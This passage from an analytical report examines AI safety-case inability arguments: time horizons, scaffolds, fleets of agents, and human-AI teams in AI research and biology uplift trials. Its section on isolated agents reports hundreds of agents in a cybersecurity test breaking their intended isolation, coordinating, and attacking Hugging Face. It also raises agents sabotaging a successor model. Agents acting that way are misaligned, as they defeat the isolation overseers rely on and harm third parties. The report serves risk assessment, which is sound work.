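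The same problem affects a developer who claims that an agent cannot complete a research project that would take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. As of March 2026, no task in METR's suite was longer than 30 hours, so the claim rests on extrapolation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that horizons double every four months. At that rate, starting from Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours in February 2026, new models would reach 160 hours in about 15 months. They would take about five months starting from the upper end of the estimate's confidence interval, and about 20 from the lower end. A developer relying on the central estimate could therefore overestimate its safety margin by about ten months.

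Testers can respond by writing longer tasks. In MirrorCode, agents must recreate a complex program without its source code. METR's progress report of June 2026 finds that current agents can complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. These tests are expensive, since one recent model used up to a billion tokens. They also favour work that a computer can grade.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, includes more open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that METR added tasks far longer than the old ones and others that depend on judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. This result is better evidence for inability than any extrapolated horizon, because the agents failed at something a successor project would require. It covers only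 a few kinds of judgement, though, and a company can leave the judgement to its staff.

Benchmarks can also overstate what agents can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons projected from benchmarks with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the projections are 33 and 41 times longer. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written code changes that had passed automatic tests. Such overstatement is a serious problem for economic forecasts. It is less serious for a developer making an inability argument, but the developer cannot treat the shorter horizons from real work as an upper limit on what agents can do, because they show observed performance on ordinary jobs.

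### Do scaffolds matter less as models improve?

If better models need less help, testers could use a simple scaffold and worry less about missing a capability. Results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, give this view some support. *From Question Answering to Task Completion (2026)* collects scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, scores range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Part of that narrowing is inevitable, because high scores leave less room for improvement. The best scaffold removed 30% of the worst one's failures for the older model and 16% for the newer ones, so by this measure its advantage about halved. *Beyond the Model (2026)* found a similar decline in the Qwen family of models, where a full-featured scaffold's advantage over a minimal one fell from about 6 points to 2.67. The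 pattern did not hold for every model, because some were too weak to make good use of the complex scaffold.

METR's *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests the idea directly by comparing METR's general scaffolds with commercial ones. Nikola Jurkovic ran Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 in METR's Triframe and in OpenAI's Codex. Triframe is more elaborate than ReAct. Before each step, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, Jurkovic recalculated the time horizons many times from randomly resampled results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, about what we would expect if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it was probably no better. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its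 result. The comparison covers only two models, and the commercial products were built for a person who checks in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended its runs with offers to a user, although no user was present.

Other comparisons find large effects in equally recent models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness (2026)* cites results on a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified, where switching from a coding scaffold to a general one cut Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. In *AgencyBench (2026)*, Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in its maker's scaffold than in a general one, though on only ten scenarios. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA (2026)* was designed to test whether the strongest models show smaller gaps on a benchmark for general assistants. *Mingbird (2026)* reports a gap of up to 28 points within one model, but we can't tell from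 that figure how the gap changed with ability.

The results conflict less than they appear to, because several good scaffolds often give a strong model about the same average score, while a badly matched one can still halve it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability (2026)* found that a scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation (2026)*, choosing the best scaffold for each task brought both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 to 100% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An inability claim about a particular dangerous task depends on the best scaffold for that task, so a tester who uses only the scaffold with the best average may miss a success.

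These studies all compare one scaffold with another, so none of them shows that the gap between an agent and a single call is closing. The token budget matters more as models improve. The AI Security Institute estimated the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability, using budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. The larger budget raised the estimate for current frontier models from about 2 hours to 14, and newer models gained more from it than older ones. For the best current models, a tester with limited money should probably spend less of it on designing clever scaffolds and more on long runs.

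### Improvement after release

An agent's capability can keep growing after the developer signs the safety case, even if the model stays the same, because users write better scaffolds, connect new tools and buy more computation. Davidson and colleagues point out that many more people can do this than can train a frontier model. They estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, while the extra training for some improvements costs less than 0.01% of the original training, which would be under $5,000 for GPT-4.

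Cheaper computation is the easiest of these changes to overlook because it requires no invention. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, has suggested that time horizons may have risen partly because of heavy spending, so that the trend shows what is possible rather than practical. When prices fall, the same performance becomes practical for more people. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* describes a cybersecurity exercise in which a model succeeded on 4.16% of attempts, at about $40 per attempt. One success costs $965 on average, even though the success rate looks close to inability.

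The data analyst in Goemans and colleagues' template, with a budget of $1,000, could buy 24 such attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 64%, and a tenfold fall in price would make success almost certain. An inability claim that limits the attacker's money covers a larger system every time computation gets cheaper. Limiting tokens instead would keep the claim fixed, but only a developer who runs the model on its own servers can enforce such a limit. Even then, a user may get round it by starting a new run with notes from the last one.

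Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", which means starting protective measures at a capability level below the dangerous one. Buhl and colleagues' imaginary safety case does the same by allowing for a year of expected gains. The size of the buffer is largely guesswork, partly because nobody knows how much several improvements achieve together. The institute's figures give a starting point for cybersecurity. If a developer tests a current frontier model with 2.5 million tokens per task and expects prices to fall twentyfold while the safety case is in force, the buffer should cover tasks about seven times longer than the test suggests, before any allowance for better scaffolds. The developer would also need to measure the buffer again for each new model, since newer models have so far gained more from the same increase in tokens.

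## What can many instances do that one agent cannot?

A fleet of agents can outperform one agent in three ways. It can make more attempts at the same task, which makes a rare success likely. It can work on many parts of a task at once, so easily divided work finishes sooner. Its agents can also coordinate, each building on what the others have found. A developer can calculate the effect of extra attempts from tests of a single agent, under assumptions that the developer can state and check. Those tests show much less about coordination, which appears only when agents run together.

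### More attempts

Let p be the chance that one run of an agent succeeds at a dangerous task. The run fails with probability 1 − p, so if n runs are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

| Number of runs | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
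| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 39% |

Suppose testers run an agent 300 times on a dangerous task and it fails every time. Let p be the agent's chance of success on each run. Solving (1 − p)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.01. If p were any higher, 300 straight failures would have had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 1%. But if p is 1%, at least one success in 1,000 runs is nearly certain. It may well be that p is zero, but the testers can't tell from 300 failures.

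Now suppose the developer wants the chance of any success in 1,000 runs to stay below 5%. Then (1 − p)<sup>1,000</sup> must be above 0.95, which requires p to be below about 0.00005. To show this with 95% confidence, the testers would need about 58,000 failures in a row. At $40 a run, as in the Irregular exercise described earlier, those tests would cost about $2.3 million. The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of deployed runs, so a fleet that makes a million runs would require about 58 million tests.

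Developers therefore can't usually show a fleet's inability by counting failures on the dangerous task itself. They need some other reason to believe that p is close to zero, such as consistent failure on much easier versions of the task.

### Copies that fail together

The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but copies of one model share the same training and often fail for the same reason. For a given average success rate, this correlation makes at least one success less likely. In the extreme case, either every copy can do the task or none can. If there is a 1% chance that every copy can do it, 1,000 runs also have a 1% chance of producing a success, compared with over 99.99% for 1,000 independent runs that each have a 1% chance.

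Correlation also weakens the test. If 300 runs all fail because of one shared blind spot, they provide little more evidence than a single run. The blind spot may come from something in the test, such as a confusing prompt or a missing tool. It could then disappear for every copy at once when users set things up differently. A developer relying on correlation needs to know what causes it.

In an early study of repeated sampling, *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had carried the same 0.02% chance, the expected coverage would have been 86%. The successes were concentrated on a few problems,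 and most of the others remained unsolved. A stronger model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, went from 15.9% to 56% on real software bugs with 250 attempts, when equal chances across the bugs would have given nearly 100%.

These models are far behind current ones, but p in the formula is the chance of success at one particular task, so replacing it with a benchmark average still gives the wrong answer. The average can also understate the risk, because a model with a low average may do well on the one task that matters.

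Some failures look like real inability. The Pythia models, a family of small open models, solved none of the same programming problems in 10,000 attempts per problem. But 10,000 failures on one problem only limit the chance of success per attempt to about 0.03%, which allows up to a 26% chance of at least one success in 1,000 more attempts.

### Recognising a success

Extra attempts help only if one success is enough and someone can recognise it. Finding a software vulnerability meets both conditions, because the agent that finds it can test it and everyone else can then use it.

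Most of the benefit of repeated attempts disappears without a reliable way to check the answers. Brown and colleagues found that on a set of mathematics problems, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.44%. When they chose a final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

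In the successor example, a thousand proposals for speeding up a training script are useful because the agents can time every one. The same number of proposed research directions is much less useful if it takes months to learn which of them are any good.

Checks help most when a task has many steps. If a project has ten steps and an agent completes each one 10% of the time, an attempt at the whole project succeeds once in 10 billion tries, so even 1,000 full attempts would almost certainly all fail. But if 100 agents attempt the first step, a program picks out a success, and 100 agents continue from there, repeating this at every step, then each step succeeds 99.997% of the time and the whole project succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. Both approaches use 1,000 runs and equally skilled agents, so the improvement comes from checking each step and passing on the result.

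A developer can therefore get the wrong answer by applying the formula to whole projects when a fleet can save its progress between steps. For such projects, testers need to measure how often agents complete each step and find out whether anyone could check the steps separately.

### Forecasting rare successes from small tests

Testers can learn more from a failed test if they know how close each attempt came to succeeding. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this idea to predict what a model will do over many more queries than anyone has tested. For each query, they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with a particular harmful behaviour. They can often calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, so they can measure chances far too small to notice by sampling.

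If n queries have probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, and so on up to p<sub>n</sub>, and the model answers each one once, the chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − p<sub>n</sub>).

A few queries often account for most of this risk. If 999 queries each have a one-in-a-million chance and one query has a 10% chance, the total is about 10.1%, nearly all from that one query. A small test will probably miss that query, so the main problem is to predict how risky the worst query will be in a larger sample.

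Jones and colleagues found that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by roughly the same factor. For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10<sup>−6</sup>) and the worst of 1,000 has one of one in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>). The negative logarithm has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, the probability is about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about one in 60 for the worst of 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest values in the test.

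In the main experiments, the harmful behaviour was giving instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes, the method underestimated the risk of the worst query in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, not just the worst ones, underestimated it in 72% of cases.

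The method has some serious limits for an inability argument. It assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and that attackers do not adapt to what they learn. The experiments also mostly measured the chance of particular words or short passages, not whether anyone could use the instructions. An agent's word probabilities do not show how likely it is to complete a month-long project, so testers would have to run the agent many times or find a measurable step whose success predicts success in the whole project.

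### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

A team of agents may do better than a single agent simply because it uses more computation. To isolate the effect of coordination, researchers compare the team with one agent that is allowed the same total computation, or with several independent attempts followed by a choice among the results.

On equal budgets, teams usually do no better than one agent. *PACE* (2026) pools many earlier comparisons. In the 114 that held thinking or the number of iterations equal, teams did about one percentage point worse on average. In one experiment on sharing information, agents did no better with real messages than with irrelevant ones, although the irrelevant ones used more tokens. In *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), a team with three specialised roles tied with a single agent at 73.9%, even when the team had two to three times the computation.

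*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for this. A summary of a text cannot contain more information about the answer than the text itself, so an agent that reads everything and uses it perfectly gains nothing by handing part of the reading to another agent. The paper's experiments supported this for questions that require several linked facts. But the argument depends on one agent using all its material well, and the single agent's advantage can disappear when it does not. A successor project would produce far more code and experimental results than one agent could consider at once.

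Results also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Kim and colleagues, who tested teams of at most four agents, found an average change of only −0.3% across all their tasks and designs, despite the large gains on financial analysis and large losses on planning. The best design gained about 9% on web browsing, while every design lost 2 to 15% on fixing software bugs. In one example from the planning task, which is set in a game, a team assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check the inventory, though a single agent could do the whole job in three quick steps.

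Debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers, has similarly mixed results. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that it raised GPT-4.1's score on short programming problems by 9.67 points. But across ten benchmarks, it lowered accuracy by 1.96 points and used 1.39 times as many tokens.

Weak results may partly reflect models' lack of practice at working together. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), language models scored only about 6% overall at every difficulty level, and larger models did not consistently do better. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in organisations, with one copy as chief executive and up to eight more as specialists, and gave every copy credit for the group's result. The trained organisation beat a single copy on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by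 3.6 points on average. The score on difficult mathematical proofs rose from 23.8% to 39.0%, but the coding score did not improve. The same organisational software lowered the scores of two other models on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Testers who build a team from a model not trained for teamwork may therefore greatly underestimate what a trained fleet could do.

Even for the trained model, coordination explained only part of the gain. A single copy using as many tokens as the whole organisation achieved about four fifths of the gain, and choosing from eight independent attempts scored about the same on average. The organisation's main advantage was speed. By the researchers' calculations, it reached similar scores about three times as fast as the single copy and nearly twice as fast as the independent attempts.

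Equal-budget studies help an engineer decide how to spend a fixed number of tokens, but a safety case has to cover everything the fleet could do with all the tokens it will have. The studies therefore don't show that fleets add little risk. Their results do suggest an easier way to test a fleet, which is to give one agent the fleet's entire token budget. This might be a reasonable approximation for a fleet of eight, but with the budget of a fleet of thousands, the agent would take far too long.

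### More labour before a deadline

Most practical tasks have a deadline. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how the number of agents affects what they can finish together in six hours. The agents had to rebuild large programs from scratch without internet access, and automatic tests compared each copy with the original. Each agent chose its own work without a manager, announced its choice to the others, and merged the finished piece into a shared version.

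On the five hardest programs in the benchmark, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. The last eightfold increase added only about four points, so returns were diminishing. On pandoc, 128 agents exceeded 30% within half an hour, a level the single agent had not reached after two hours.

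These results show that a fleet can achieve more in six hours than any of its members can. Larger fleets also used much more computation, so it is unclear how much coordination contributed. The gain on software is consistent with the losses that Kim and colleagues found, because fixing one bug is a small job that is hard to share, while a large program has many parts that agents can write separately.

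Communication takes more resources as fleets grow. If all agents can talk to each other, ten agents form 45 possible pairs and 1,024 agents form 523,776. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* proposes limiting this overhead by restricting which agents can interact. The agents in *Agensh* partly solved the problem themselves. In the group of 1,024, several specialised in merging other agents' work, and when one of them failed, agents with the same expertise took over.

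OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is the most impressive result from a large fleet so far. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that solved the problem had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The whole effort used 2.7 million messages and 130 billion output tokens. A computer then checked the proof. The agents did not work entirely alone. OpenAI's researchers gave different groups different versions of the problem and passed useful ideas between them, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the mathematicians' direction.

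Nobody reported giving the problem to one agent with the same budget, which would hardly have been practical, since an agent writing 100 tokens a second would need about 41 years to write 130 billion. Yet the 10,000 agents wrote an average of at most about 13 million output tokens each, well within what testers already allow for a single run. A tester could see one agent fail with a generous share of the total budget and still learn very little about whether the fleet would succeed.

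### Why serial work limits a fleet

Some work has to happen in order, and extra agents cannot speed it up. If a project contains S weeks of serial work and D weeks of work that agents can divide, then n agents need at least

S + D/n

weeks. This is a form of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program can run on many processors.

Suppose one agent would take 100 weeks to build a successor. Eighty of those weeks are work that could be split among agents, such as writing code, cleaning data and running small unrelated experiments. The other 20 weeks consist of experiments that each depend on the previous result, followed by the final training run. Ten agents would then need 28 weeks and 100 agents would need 20.8, but no number of agents could finish in under 20 weeks.

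Coordination raises the total further. If each agent adds 0.05 weeks of meetings, merging and repeated work, the quickest fleet has 40 agents and takes 24 weeks. A fleet of 1,000 would take 70 weeks if all its agents took part, but it could still finish in 24 weeks because its operator could leave 960 of them idle.

Serial time also depends on hardware. Suppose the agents spend 12 of the serial weeks on 12 yes-or-no design choices, each requiring a one-week experiment. With enough chips, they could test all eight combinations of three choices in the same week and finish in four weeks, using 32 experiments instead of 12. Testing every combination of all 12 choices at once would take 4,096 experiments, so hardware soon limits how many choices they can test together. The final training run is also hard to shorten, because its length depends on the number and speed of the chips rather than the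 number of agents.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise attributes much of the pace of AI research to how fast researchers can run experiments and how many they can run at once. It also describes a smaller project well suited to parallel work, in which several agents investigated how a weaker model might supervise a stronger one and shared their findings as they went. They recovered 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, compared with about 23% for two human researchers over roughly a week. The agents ran for a total of 800 hours, which would take one agent more than a month. However, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

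Serial limits are useful to a developer because they apply to a fleet of any size. If reliable evidence shows that certain steps must take 20 weeks on the available hardware, no number of agents can finish sooner. But such a limit supports only a claim about speed, because a fleet that needs at least 20 weeks to build a successor may still be able to build one.

### When isolated agents form a group

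Agents that a developer intends to keep separate may still communicate and act together. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending to keep each one isolated. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 of the agents had made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of those agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

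The test's designers meant to measure what one agent could do on one task, but hundreds of agents acted as a group on a shared project. Some assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They relied on expert judgement rather than a controlled comparison. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which could also redact non-public information from their account.

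Once the agents were in contact, one agent's result could depend on another's work, so no formula based on independent attempts would have described their runs correctly. The agents formed the organisation themselves during the test, so nobody had to design it.

An inability argument that treats a fleet as many separate agents depends on keeping those agents isolated. Isolation is a safeguard, so this part of the safety case is a control argument, and the developer needs evidence that the isolation works. Without that evidence, the developer has to assess, as one system, all the agents that could contact each other.

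## When should human users count as part of the system?

Agents inside a company rarely work for long without people. Someone gives them a goal, reads what they produce and decides what to try next. The widest of the four boundaries, the human-AI deployment, includes those people. Developers already draw the boundary this widely for some harms but not others.

### Misuse claims and autonomy claims

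A misuse claim is about what a person could do with an AI system. For example, testing the claim "This model cannot give a novice serious help with a biological weapon" requires deciding who counts as a novice. An autonomy claim is about what AI systems could do on their own, such as copying themselves to an outside server. Testers usually check autonomy claims by running agents without human help.

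It makes sense to count human users as part of the system in misuse scenarios but not in typical autonomy scenarios, because the people involved have different aims. Someone who misuses a model wants the harm to happen and will try to make up for the model's weaknesses. In a typical autonomy scenario, an AI system pursues an aim its developer never intended, and the staff would stop it if they noticed. A test of that scenario would overstate the danger if it gave the AI system expert human helpers.

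In the successor example, engineers at an AI company use agents to build a more capable model, so nobody is misusing the agents and the agents are not acting alone. According to Anthropic, its staff now supply the goal and Claude can work out the method, but people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. Testers who run the agents alone therefore leave out human judgement that the agents can draw on in everyday work.

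### The argument for including people

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm depends on what the whole deployment achieves.
2. People in the deployment supply abilities that the AI systems lack.
3. So the AI systems' inability to do something alone does not limit the harm.

The harm depends on the whole deployment in some cases but not others. If the worry is that AI development will move too fast for anyone to check the results, a successor built by 500 engineers and 10,000 agents is as worrying as one built by the agents alone. If the worry is instead that agents will sabotage the successor by hiding a flaw in it, the engineers would not knowingly help, but they might help by accident, for instance by repairing a piece of code without realising what it was for.

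People still supply abilities that models lack. Anthropic showed its models the start of real research sessions, stopping at 129 moments just before the researcher took a wrong turn, and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic chose both sets of moments based on how well the researcher had done, so neither figure measures who is right more often overall. But the results suggest that a researcher and a model could choose better together than either could alone, provided they could tell which suggestion was better.

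Human users should count as part of the system only if they can fill the gap that the inability claim relies on. Suppose agents cannot build a successor because they choose poor experiments. Staff who choose experiments every week can fill that gap, just as one agent's capability completes another's in Spera's model. But if the obstacle is a training run that takes three months on the available chips, more staff will not help. A developer can extend an AI-only result to the human-AI deployment when the staff cannot do the missing step either.

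### Reasons to leave people out

An engineer who helps agents build a dangerous system may also be the person who would stop it, and a safety case can deal with these two roles separately. The inability argument can count her as part of the system because her skills add to what the deployment can do, while her willingness to step in belongs in a control argument. A developer who counts her vigilance but not her help considers only the ways staff reduce risk. Her vigilance also has limits, since Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as agents produce more code.

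What a model can do with a user depends heavily on the user's skill, so an experienced virologist and a philosophy student will get different results from the same model. Goemans and colleagues handle this by specifying the user. A developer assessing its own research staff knows who the users are, but it also needs to know what they could do without the AI, because an expert's strong result may come mostly from the expert's own skill.

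A claim about what a system can do does not settle who is responsible for harm, so including users does not shift the blame to them from the AI system and the company that built it. Including users also gives the developer a larger claim to defend. The more practical danger is that a developer could test a model with people who use it badly and then present their failure as the model's inability.

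### Novices with language models in biology

Early biology uplift experiments, which compared people with and without an AI system, were mostly small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory studies from 2025, one with eight participants and one with ten. Two larger studies appeared in 2026, and their results look very different.

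Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the others had only the internet. The researchers randomly assigned the 47 participants with technical backgrounds to one condition, and the other ten alternated between the two. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the problem sets had results from experts who had only the internet. Novices with models beat those experts on three of the four, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

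The models often did even better alone than when novices used them. For these problems, an AI-only test would have given a more cautious estimate of the danger than a test with novices.

A language model cannot handle a pipette, so laboratory work needs a person or a robot. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet with or without language models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that together simulate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

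This result is weaker evidence of inability than it first appears, because a trial with only nine completions in total could not have detected a moderate difference. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models making novices somewhat less likely to succeed and with models more than doubling their chances.

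Wrong advice from models may have caused some of the failures in the trial, which many readers took as evidence that hands-on skill was the main barrier. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) checked that interpretation against participants' chat logs and laboratory notebooks. In one task, 60 participants with access to models requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, or 21% of the 56. But the notebooks showed that just 29 people had used suitable materials and a suitable method in their final attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%. Choosing the materials was a purely computational step, and the models often gave wrong advice about it. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

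A failed uplift trial can reflect a weakness in the model that the next release removes. Luca Righetti, who helped run a laboratory trial of this kind, writes in a note for METR (2026) that the trial took four people more than a year to run, and that four new frontier models came out while participants were in the laboratory. He adds that such trials measure the combined effect of a model's capability and people's ability to use it. About 40% of the participants who had access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model diagnose a failed experiment. A determined attacker could spend longer learning to use the model, so the trial may understate what a novice could achieve.

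The trial was still informative. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast the results, as described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Righetti, the outcome surprised most of the experts and superforecasters, and several lowered their estimates of current risk.

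Developers also choose what to compare a model with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's new model, Beam, gives a novice more help than another company's model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a virus. This comparison can support the claim that releasing Beam adds little to the danger, but not the claim that Beam gives novices little help, since both models might help a great deal. The trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection notes that the result was not statistically significant.

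### Experienced developers with coding tools

Experts can gain less from AI than novices, because they need less help and have more to lose from bad suggestions. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported METR's first trial with software developers. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

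Those tools are well out of date, but the trial shows that a human-AI team's observed performance can fall well short of what the team could achieve. The developers could have ignored the AI, but they used it when it didn't help, and this slowed them down.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

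METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, the kind of task where AI helps most.

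Testing any claim about uplift requires a record of how people perform without AI, which becomes harder to get as they come to depend on their agents. This applies to the claim that a company's staff and agents do not make progress much faster than the staff would alone.

### Human-AI teams and the better of the two

A human-AI team can outperform the person in it and still do worse than the AI alone. Researchers who pool many experiments measure such differences with Hedges' g, which is approximately

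g = (mean score of the team − mean score of the comparison) / standard deviation of scores,

with a small correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that the team scored half a standard deviation higher.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments with generative AI from 420 papers. Human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the teams did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier review by the same researchers, found a similar shortfall (g = −0.23) across 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI.

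The evidence does not show that people add to a strong AI system so rarely that testing the AI alone is enough. Because g measures observed performance, a negative value may mean only that people and AI combined their skills badly. The results also varied widely between experiments. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which is closer to how research staff work with agents, but other features of those experiments may explain the difference.

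Most experiments also give people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers in the earlier review and found that most of them overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants how their decisions turned out. Studies that gave such feedback showed somewhat better teamwork, though this finding is tentative. An engineer who works with agents every day gets plenty of feedback, since a bad suggestion may crash a training run. The average from short experiments therefore probably understates what an experienced research team can do.

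### Code output and research speed at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they used to, though it gives the earlier period as 2021 to 2025 in one place and as 2024 in another. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, with engineers directing and reviewing the work, so the eightfold increase reflects people and agents working together. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

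METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. He starts with a standard economic model in which a researcher's output is

Y = c<sup>β</sup> r<sup>1−β</sup>,

where c is the amount of code, r is the amount of everything else a researcher does, such as thinking and writing, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If code output grows by a factor of M and everything else stays the same, total output grows by a factor of M<sup>β</sup>. Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time, so the factor is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. He calls this researcher uplift. He then changes some of the assumptions:

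| Assumption | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|
| Eight times as much code, all equally valuable | 2.83 |
| AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code | 2.33 to 2.66 |
| As above, and AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function | 1.84 to 2.08 |
| All code equally valuable, and AI also speeds up other work by 1.3 times | 3.22 |

The uplift estimate depends heavily on β, which Kwa admits he does not know well. The formula would give an uplift of about 1.9 if coding had taken 30% of researchers' time, and about 4.3 if it had taken 70%. How easily extra code can substitute for other research work barely affects the result, partly because of a mathematical coincidence at values near eight. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

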